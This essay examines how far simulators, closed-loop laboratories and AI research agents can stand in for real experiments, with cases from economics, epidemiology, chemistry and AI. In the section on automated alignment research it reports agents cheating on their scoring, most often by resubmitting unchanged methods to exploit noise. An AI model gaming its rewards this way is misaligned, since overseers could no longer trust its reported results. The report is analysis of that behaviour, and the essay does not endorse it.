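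The DSGE model often had the smallest errors of the three, but all three forecasts were poor. For forecasts one or more quarters ahead, the model explained almost none of the variation in inflation and less than 10% of the variation in economic growth. The 95% range for its inflation forecasts six quarters ahead was 3.6 percentage points wide. Predicting the period's average every time did about as well, although no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

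Edge and Gürkaynak argue that this failure may be weak evidence about the model's quality. In a house with a good thermostat, for example, the temperature barely moves, and the remaining movement comes from unforeseen draughts that even a perfect model of the house could not forecast. Likewise, a competent central bank offsets every rise in inflation that it can see coming, so only the surprises remain. An earlier study of years when inflation swung widely had found the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts excellent.

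So a model that forecasts badly may still predict correctly what would happen if the bank changed its policy. But if a right model and a wrong one would both forecast badly, the bank can't tell from the forecasts which one it has. Anyone who wants to train an agent in such a model would need to check it against natural experiments or other evidence about how the economy responds to policy.

### COVID-19 forecasts and scenarios

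The COVID-19 pandemic produced the largest public archive of epidemic forecasts recorded in advance. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) scored 28 of the models on weekly deaths over 79 weeks. One was a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at the previous week's level, with a margin of error taken from past changes.

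Only 18 of the 28 beat this baseline. The best, an ensemble that combined all the teams' forecasts, had 39% less error than the baseline. It was rarely the most accurate forecast in a given week, but it was the only one to beat the baseline in every state. Some teams were badly overconfident. Three models gave ranges that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time but did so only about a third of the time.

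Errors in forecasts of deaths were about 76% larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. For two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead, errors at that range were roughly three to four times their one-week errors. The models tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some waves, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. Cramer and colleagues point out that people may also react to a forecast and change the outcome.

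Officials also wanted scenarios, which project what would happen under certain assumptions, such as a given level of vaccination. In 2023, Howerton and colleagues evaluated a second American archive and found that its scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks, until a new variant made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, a combination of models was again more reliable than any single model.

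Even this record leaves out the projections that mattered most. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Britain if neither the government nor the public did anything about the virus. Both acted within days, so the figure can't be checked against what happened. An agent deciding whether to impose a lockdown would need accurate projections for both options, but could test only the projection for the option it chose.

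### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in September 1992. Its laboratories still have to report every year on whether the ageing weapons would work. They rely on old test data, laboratory experiments on components, inspections of dismantled weapons and detailed simulations.

The assessors compare a weapon's margin, M, with their uncertainty, U. If a component needs at least 5 units of energy to set off the next stage, and they estimate that it receives 8 give or take 2, then M is 3, U is 2 and M/U is 1.5. A ratio comfortably above 1 supports confidence in the weapon. But the ratio is only as reliable as the estimate of U, which cannot include faults that nobody has thought of.

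Component tests have settled some important questions. Engineers worried that plutonium might deteriorate within a few decades, but a 2006 review, based on experiments that included artificially aged plutonium, concluded that most of the weapons' plutonium cores would last at least a century. Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design the weapons, also check each other's work with separate programs, although both draw on the same old tests.

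Laser fusion shows how far wrong such simulations can be. Simulations at Livermore indicated that its laser could ignite a capsule of fusion fuel, but by the end of the first campaign in 2012 the capsules had released several times less energy than predicted. Ignition took another ten years. The weapons assessments are probably more reliable, because the existing weapons stay close to designs that engineers once exploded. For the same reason, their reliability is weak evidence that simulations would be right about a new design. None of these weapons has been exploded since 1992 to check whether the yearly judgements are correct.

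### Simulated people

The most useful simulator for strategy would simulate people. Language models seem suited to this because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried this approach in 2024 with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer questioned each person for about two hours, and a language model then read the transcript and answered surveys as that person.

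The agents gave the same answers as their human originals on a large social survey about 69% of the time. When the participants answered again two weeks later, they repeated only about 81% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, that the agents were 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. Agents that knew only a person's demographic details scored 71% on the same measure. The interview agents scored lower, at 66%, in economic games that involved money.

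Luke Hewitt and colleagues, also in 2024, tested whether GPT-4 could predict how people respond to a change by asking it to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which measured 476 effects. Predicted and real effects had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies unpublished when the model's training data ended, so the model wasn't just recalling results. But most of these experiments measured what people said immediately after reading something. Accuracy was considerably lower in very large studies that compared many ways of achieving the same goal, especially when they measured behaviour outside a survey.

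In a larger test of individual simulations in 2025, Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues built "digital twins" of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared twins and people in 19 new studies. The twins' answers were about 75% accurate, no better than those of simulated people given only demographic details. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they simulated averaged only about 0.2, although this was higher than with demographic details alone. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If nearly everyone rates a product 4 or 5 out of 5, twins that always answer 4 will be close nearly every time without showing who likes the product more.

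Political scientists found a similar problem in 2024 when they had ChatGPT answer a national election survey. Its answers were close to the real ones on average, but they varied too little, and the relationships between them were often wrong. Small changes in wording also altered the results, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

In a 2025 review of simulations of whole groups, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg call validation the field's central challenge. They found that many studies judged a simulation by whether its behaviour looked believable, which is weak evidence because language models are very good at producing believable text. Supporters reply that a cheap simulation can help researchers choose which experiments to run on real people. That use is sensible because the real experiment then reveals the simulator's mistakes. All these results come from models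 that have since been replaced by stronger ones, so the accuracy may have improved.

### From average answers to strategy

Too little variation among simulated people, the fault that the election study found in ChatGPT's answers, can lead to a bad decision even when every average is correct. Suppose that half of a company's 100 customers would pay up to $10 for a product and the other half up to $30, while a simulator's customers would all pay up to $20. The simulated average is correct, but an agent trained in the simulator would charge $20 and expect $2,000. Only 50 real customers would buy at that price, bringing in $1,000, while charging $30 would have earned $1,500.

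Finding the best action also requires a better simulator than predicting the effect of a typical one. Suppose an agent picks the best of 1,000 messages by their simulated effects, and simulated and real effects are jointly normal. If their correlation is 0.85, the chosen message's real effect will be about 2.8 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.3, it will be about 1.0 above. Hewitt and colleagues found a high correlation across effects from many different experiments, but predictions were worse for similar messages with the same aim, which are what a strategist has to choose between. An agent that writes its own messages could also exploit the simulator by finding wording that works on the language model but not on people.

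Simulators are also harder to check for long projects, because people remember what the strategist did and change their behaviour, while a survey experiment asks each person only once. A simulated customer could answer every survey question as a real customer would and still keep accepting the same empty promise for a year. An agent trained with that simulated customer would learn to make empty promises.

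A convincing test would train strategies in the simulator, try each on real people for as long as the intended use lasts, and compare the simulated ranking with the real one. Engineers make the same comparison for robots. The test is practical for advertisements, because a company can show each version to thousands of people in a day. For election campaigns, each trial takes years, and a ranking that was accurate for the last election might not hold for voters and rivals who have learned from it.

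## Reports from laboratories that run their own experiments

Many questions in chemistry and biology don't require a simulator, because a laboratory can run real experiments. A closed-loop laboratory can run them day and night.

### How the software chooses an experiment

Most of these laboratories repeat five steps:

1. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts the outcome of each untried experiment and how uncertain that prediction is.
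2. A selection rule weighs promising experiments against uncertain ones and picks the next.
3. Robots carry it out.
4. Instruments measure the result.
5. The software adds the result to its data and refits the model.

This method is called Bayesian optimization. A common selection rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment will beat the best result so far, counting any failure as zero. If the best result is b, and the model predicts a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

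EI = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Suppose a laboratory wants a brighter crystal, its best so far scores 50, and it can try one of two recipes:

| Recipe | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 50 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51 | 1 | 84% | 1.08 |
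| B | 48 | 6 | 37% | 1.53 |

The rule picks B because B might do much better than the current best, even though it will probably do worse. Suppose B then scores 47. The model now predicts about 47 for similar recipes, with much less uncertainty, so their expected improvement falls almost to zero and the laboratory tries A.

Other rules can lead to different choices. Milad Abolhasani, whose group has built several such laboratories, says in NC State's *Speeding Up Scientific Discovery* (2026) that his software picks the experiment most likely to find the desired material. Under that rule, the software would pick A if any score above 50 will do, but B if the material must score 55, because B has a 12% chance of reaching that score and A has almost none.

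Expected improvement measures only the expected gain from the next experiment. That is reasonable when a failed experiment wastes a few drops of chemicals, but it would be a poor way for a company to choose experiments if this month's experiment changes how customers behave next month.

### From yeast to nanocrystals

*Genesis* (2024) describes two early robot scientists that Ross King's group built, Adam and Eve. Adam formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes and tested them by growing yeast. The group calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Eve searched for drugs, and its main discovery was that triclosan, an antimicrobial in toothpaste, blocks an enzyme in malaria parasites, including drug-resistant ones.

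King's group has since added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) says the new system identifies open questions about yeast, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and refines its own knowledge. The paper behind the announcement reports, for example, that glutamate and spermine together slow the growth of yeast more than their separate effects would suggest. King says people are still needed to set priorities, interpret the wider context and develop research programmes.

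PoLARIS, another of Abolhasani's laboratories, makes light-emitting crystals a few billionths of a metre thick. Each experiment takes place in a droplet flowing through a tube, and instruments measure the droplet's brightness automatically. According to NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*, PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and found the brightest lead-free crystals of their kind. People chose the ingredients and the goal, and the software chose the amounts, temperatures and reaction times.

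There were billions of possible recipes, so 120 experiments can only be enough if similar recipes give similar results. Small changes in temperature or concentration often change the result only slightly, but a few extra troops can reverse the outcome of a battle.

The same approach works in other branches of chemistry. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes Flex-Cat, which used Bayesian optimization to run 680 experiments on catalysts. But *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that the conclusions of biological systems like these depend on the measurement and the range of options that people supply, so even a system that starts with no data has a limited set of actions.

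### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks let a language model design experiments aimed at making a standard fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The experiments used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

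GPT-5 designed plates with 78 recipes each, repeated four times. A program rejected designs that the equipment could not carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients and incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and instruments measured the fluorescence. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 29,500 recipes. The best recipe made protein at $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram for the best published recipe.

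People mostly loaded and unloaded supplies during the experiments, but between rounds they wrote the robots' instructions and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. When GPT-5 noted that repeats of the same recipe gave very different results, staff tested and changed the stock solutions. After the third round, they also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract.

These changes make it hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, when the better DNA and extract arrived and GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and a copy of the best published recipe. In GPT-5's favour, it had suggested several of that recipe's important ingredients before seeing it. A fair test would give an ordinary Bayesian optimizer the same ingredients and number of plates.

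The $422 figure also comes from small tubes that people handled, because the reaction works better with more oxygen than the robots' plates provide. The winning recipe made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but 0.29 in plates. Of the six leading recipes, the one that made the most protein in plates came fifth in tubes. The plate measurements were noisy, so this difference in ranking may be partly chance. Even so, the robots were optimizing a substitute for the result that the team reported, which resembles the sim-to-real gap on a small scale, although every experiment was real.

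Retesting the best recipes also helped correct for luck in their original scores. Repeats typically varied by 17%, so an average of four repeats had a standard error of about 8.5%. If all 7,809 recipes in the last round had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about 32% above average by chance. This is the optimizer's curse again, caused here by measurement error instead of simulator error.

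Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480 plates GPT-5 designed. In one, a faulty unit conversion left the wells with no added ingredients except two sugars. The success was fairly specific to the protein in the test. When the team used one of the leading recipes to make twelve other proteins, they detected nine, and only six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

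### Turning a request into robot instructions

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs has a narrower role. It turns a scientist's plain-language description of an experiment into instructions for a robot that dispenses liquids, but it does not choose which experiment to run.

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 versions of its system ten times each on five experiments, comparing the system's instructions with ones people had written. Language models that reason step by step made far smaller errors in the amounts of chemicals, more than 85% smaller on complex tasks. Models without this ability often misread a 1% solution as the pure chemical. Having the system check its own work also helped. The best version's typical error was about 3% of the range of amounts in the experiment.

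A robot can fail to complete an experiment even when its instructions are correct. R&D World reports that the robot fully carried out only two of the five. An expert who worked with AutoLabs improved the results but still missed some errors, including an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. When non-experts answered AutoLabs's questions, the results were worse than when it made the decisions itself. Panapitiya and colleagues used GPT-4o and o3-mini, so a current model might do considerably better.

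### The A-Lab dispute

A robot can also carry out an experiment correctly and misread the result. The best-known case is the A-Lab, run by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, where robots mix and heat ingredients to make inorganic powders. The robots then pass X-rays through the product, and software compares the X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target crystal. If the two don't match, the software changes the recipe and the robots try again.

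In November 2023, the A-Lab's developers reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days from 58 attempted targets, a success rate of 71%. Computer calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon raised serious objections online, then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University on a full reanalysis.

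*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined the A-Lab's 41 compounds and two more that it had made with human help. The paper concluded that none of the 43 was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known.

The main problem was disorder, in which different elements share one set of positions in a crystal at random, as sodium and potassium can in a mixed crystal of their chlorides. The A-Lab's targets were ordered crystals, in which each element has its own positions, because calculations are much easier for these. An ordered crystal may be a new material even if chemists have long known the disordered version, but the two can have nearly identical X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues concluded that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known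 disordered compounds.

They also criticized how the software tested its hypotheses. It looked for evidence that the target was present, but it should also have checked whether known materials could explain the same pattern. In their view, automated analysis of these X-ray patterns was not yet reliable.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do on its own. That aim may justify the experiment as a demonstration of automation, but it does not help establish whether a particular material exists.

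In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*. They say that by "new" they meant materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake. They then analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this new analysis, and the official count is now 36 out of 57, or 63%.

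The correction settles the question of novelty mostly in the critics' favour, but the two sides still count successes differently. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out that the corrected total includes partly disordered versions of the targets. Counting these may be acceptable in a test of whether the robots can make roughly the right compound, but not to an engineer who needs a property that only the ordered crystal has.

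Di Gianluca and colleagues also tested 34 predicted compounds from three databases themselves, by melting the ingredients together. Only four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported before, and ten formed disordered versions of the predicted crystals. The researchers had tried to exclude known compounds, but a later search found old papers on three of the compounds they had made, so people can also mistake a compound missing from a database for a new one. Predictions can be much more accurate for well-understood chemical families. In an earlier study of one such family, 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed as expected.

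A mistaken measurement does more harm inside a closed loop than in a single experiment. Once the software wrongly reports success, the laboratory stops improving the recipe, and a model trained on the result learns that the recipe works. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that the A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, so an uncorrected fault could also produce false results about 100 times as fast. Checking a random sample with a different instrument would reveal many such faults, but it would slow the laboratory down.

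### What automation can and cannot shorten

Suppose one round of an experiment takes w hours for the process itself and h hours for handling, analysis and choosing what to do next. If automation makes the second part s times faster, the whole round becomes faster by a factor of

(w + h) / (w + h/s)

Even a hundredfold improvement in handling can make little difference. In these examples, the handling times are invented:

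| Experiment | Process itself | Handling and choosing | Overall gain if s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction in a droplet | 5 minutes | 2 hours | 20 times faster |
| Cell-free protein synthesis | 20 hours | 28 hours | 2.4 times faster |
| Test of ageing | 24 months | 1 month | 1.04 times faster |

Nanowerk (2025) explains that many flow laboratories wait for each reaction to finish before they measure it. They could collect more data per hour by measuring continuously while the mixture changes. Running at night also saves time, although the A-Lab still needs help when a rack jams or a sample spills. According to Sisson, an alert goes to a sleeping graduate student, who can log in from bed and try to fix the problem.

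The GPT-5 project was still far from the biological limit. Six rounds of incubation would have taken five days if all the plates in each round had incubated together, but the project took six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science and that autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. This laboratory completed only about one round a month, and its main advantage so far has been the number of recipes it could test in each round.

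Other delays are part of what the experiment measures, so robots cannot shorten them. These delays are the physical part of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limit. Yeast can double in about 90 minutes, but human cells in a dish often take a day. A drug that is supposed to extend life by five years needs a trial that lasts years.

Researchers often avoid such delays by measuring something quicker, such as whether a tumour shrinks, or by heating a material to age it faster. These substitutes need validation just as a simulator does. Doctors once gave some heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a known sign of danger. In 1989, a large trial found that two of the drugs suppressed them but more than doubled the death rate. A closed-loop laboratory rewarded for suppressing irregular heartbeats would have counted both drugs as successes.

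*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution almost instantly and at negligible cost. Methods that generate huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved on results in those two fields that had stood for decades. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer.

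Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible drugs work, and a test passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. About 58 drugs will pass, but only 8 of them will work. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave about 9 drugs, of which 6 work. If the second test shares the first one's flaws, it may remove hardly any of the false positives. A robot that repeats the same measurement reduces random error but will not correct flaws in the measurement itself.

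Zitnik and her co-authors expect scientists to keep choosing which experiments to pursue, while software continuously checks hypotheses against new results. They say that evidence of fully closed loops in biomedicine is still often anecdotal. A learning system needs many comparable attempts, but *ChemWorld* (2026) notes that samples, instrument access and turnaround time limit how often a physical laboratory can repeat an experiment under matched conditions.

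### Whether models of cells could replace experiments

An accurate simulator of a living cell would remove many of these limits. Several groups have trained neural networks on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, hoping to predict the effects of switching a gene on or off.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such networks in 2025. One test used human cancer cells in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes, one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs. Every network predicted these less accurately than a simple rule that adds the two genes' separate effects. If one gene raises a measurement by 2 and another raises it by 1, the rule predicts that together they raise it by 3.

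The rule cannot predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. A good simulator would be most valuable for predicting these interactions, but the networks were no better at finding them than a model that assumed nothing in the cell would change. For single genes not in the training data, no network consistently beat simple averages or a linear model.

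Newer results are more encouraging but disputed. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, released State, a model trained on data from more than 100 million cells exposed to drugs or genetic changes. The institute reported that State outperformed earlier methods, including simple ones. Henry Miller and colleagues argued the same year that common tests underrate neural networks. Most genes barely respond to a given change, so predicting the average response can score well while missing the few genes that matter. Using measures designed to avoid this problem, they found that several networks beat the simple predictions.

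That criticism is reasonable, but it also means a model's ranking depends on the score researchers choose. An agent trained inside such a model would have the same problem, because it could earn a high reward by getting thousands of unimportant genes right. The tests also mostly cover gene activity in lab-grown cells soon after a single change, so they do not show whether a treatment would work in a patient years later.

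A cell model can be useful without replacing experiments. It could serve as the predictive model in step 1 of the loop, proposing a few hundred promising changes out of millions. Experiments on real cells would then expose many of its errors within days, before a later choice depended on them.

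## Automated experiments on computers, including AI research

An experiment on a computer program takes only as long as the program needs to run, unlike an experiment on living cells. An engineer who wants a faster way to sort a list can time each attempt on their own machine. That running time is the outcome that matters, so no simulator is needed. A failed attempt wastes a few seconds of computing and the result is hard to dispute, and conditions were much the same when AlphaZero learned chess.

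### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to search for better programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. A user supplies a working program, however poor, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It draws several earlier programs and their scores from a database.
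2. A language model studies them and proposes changes to one.
3. Computers run the changed program and score it.
4. Promising programs go into the database for later rounds.

This resembles the loop in an automated laboratory, but without robots. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used smaller language models and needed millions of proposals, each quick to test. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, so testing each one can take about 100 hours of computing. This difference somewhat supports Byrnes's view that better discernment reduces the need for evidence, although AlphaEvolve's models also received more information about earlier attempts.

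AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method taught in schools multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Using his method twice, first on 2 × 2 blocks and then within them, reduces the 4 × 4 total to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method needing only 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

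The saving grows with matrix size, because each entry can itself be a block of numbers. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of the new method use about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Anyone can check the method with algebra, without trusting AlphaEvolve. Fewer multiplications do not guarantee a faster program, since additions and moving data also take time, so the score that settled the mathematical question was only a proxy for speed.

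Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve running times directly. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made one component of the Gemini models' training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That component must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. Google Cloud also reports that a better way of scheduling jobs recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A scheduler is harder to test, because it is scored on past jobs and future jobs may differ.

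These figures come from Google itself. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some evidence from outside Google that the general approach works. It describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The loop also depends on people to define a good score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

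### Proof checkers

Many mathematical claims are general rules, which a program cannot prove by checking examples, no matter how many. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that mathematics produced by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it.

A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows by a permitted rule from the axioms, the stated assumptions or earlier results. If a language model proposes a thousand flawed proofs, the checker will reject them all. Like the code executor in Absolute Zero, the checker can reward an agent without human help. Nearly every attempt at a hard theorem fails, but an agent can get more frequent feedback by proving smaller results along the way.

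The checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone mistakenly writes a theorem about whole numbers that are both above 10 and below 5. No such numbers exist, so any claim about all of them is true, and the checker will accept a valid but worthless proof. A proof can also be correct but uninteresting.

### Agents that run AI experiments

AI research also takes place on computers, but only some of its questions have such clear answers. A timer can show whether training code runs faster. A small training run can show whether a new method will improve a large model only if results from small runs predict results from large ones. It takes judgement to decide which question is worth months of work, or whether the evidence for an answer is convincing.

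Agents have improved fastest on tasks where a score is enough feedback. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic measured its own models, and the results depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. It warns against reading them as speed-ups in real training, but they are still useful for comparing models on the same task.

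In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. For up to 48 hours, an agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

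Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the gap to perfection that training had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average would be 40%, but its geometric mean would be zero. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

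Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the top scorer from so many inflates its score, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The result may reflect the value of 150 rounds of feedback as much as the agents' research ability.

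Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise in the scoring would give it a higher score.

### Small training runs as simulators of large ones

Developers cannot afford to try every idea in a full-sized training run, so they try most of them in small ones. A small run is a real experiment, but it also simulates the large run, so it can have a sim-to-real gap.

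Suppose the error of a standard method is 4 × C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing relative to the smallest run, and the error of a new method is 4.2 × C^(−0.06). These invented formulas have the shape that researchers often find when they plot a model's error against computing:

| Computing | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.20 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 3.66 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.19 |
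| 1,000 | 2.83 | 2.77 |

An agent that tested only the smallest run would discard the method that works best at full size. With runs at three sizes, it would see the gap between methods closing. Researchers fit curves called scaling laws to runs of different sizes to detect such trends, but extrapolating from them is safe only if the pattern continues. AlphaEvolve can also test programs on a small scale first to save computation, which could eliminate a program whose advantage appears only in larger tests.

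The problem seems to be common in practice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms multiplied the efficiency of the early, most general stage of training by 1.5 each year at small scale, but by 2.5 at the largest scale. Over five years, efficiency would increase about 8 times in small runs and 98 times in the largest ones.

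An extreme version of this pattern would make capability, C, depend on algorithms, A, and training compute, T, as

C = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, improving A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. Agents could then invent excellent algorithms that bring no benefit until someone builds more data centres. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because growth in computing made those worth looking for. If computing stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds.

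Direct tests of transfer have had mixed results. The methods from Chen and colleagues' experiment still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another project, Anthropic had agents study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers closed 23% of it in about a week. But Anthropic says the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those it sells.

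Developers can avoid the gap by experimenting on the large model itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for that same audit, so 65% may be too high.

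Short runs can also miss faults that emerge slowly. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each test expensive. They worry that safety research could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more open-ended work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when the data a model receives have changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing for experiments for each question. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

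The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other, it tried several ways to detect changes in the data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work.

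These failures occurred despite ample feedback. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewing program rejected every draft. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both used less than half their budget for model use. It is also unclear whether such reviewers could provide a reliable reward for training. Kirgis and colleagues point out that with only two papers, both poor, they could not tell whether the reviewers recognized quality or would have rejected every paper.

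The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Several of the researchers, including Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but newer models might do better.

The two rejected papers were easy to recognize as bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a more dangerous outcome, in which research looks compelling but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

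Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It asked models what to do next at 129 moments when its researchers had gone down a wrong path. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models that cannot yet direct a project may therefore still be useful for catching mistakes.

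### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

If agents improve AI research and that research produces better agents, progress might accelerate. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 survey of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Both figures come from Anthropic, which thinks the first almost certainly overstates productivity and the second is probably somewhat too high.

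Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing. Their condition is

r × x × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The constant c is 6.5, the number of points that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The unknown is x, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. With these values of r and c, x must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

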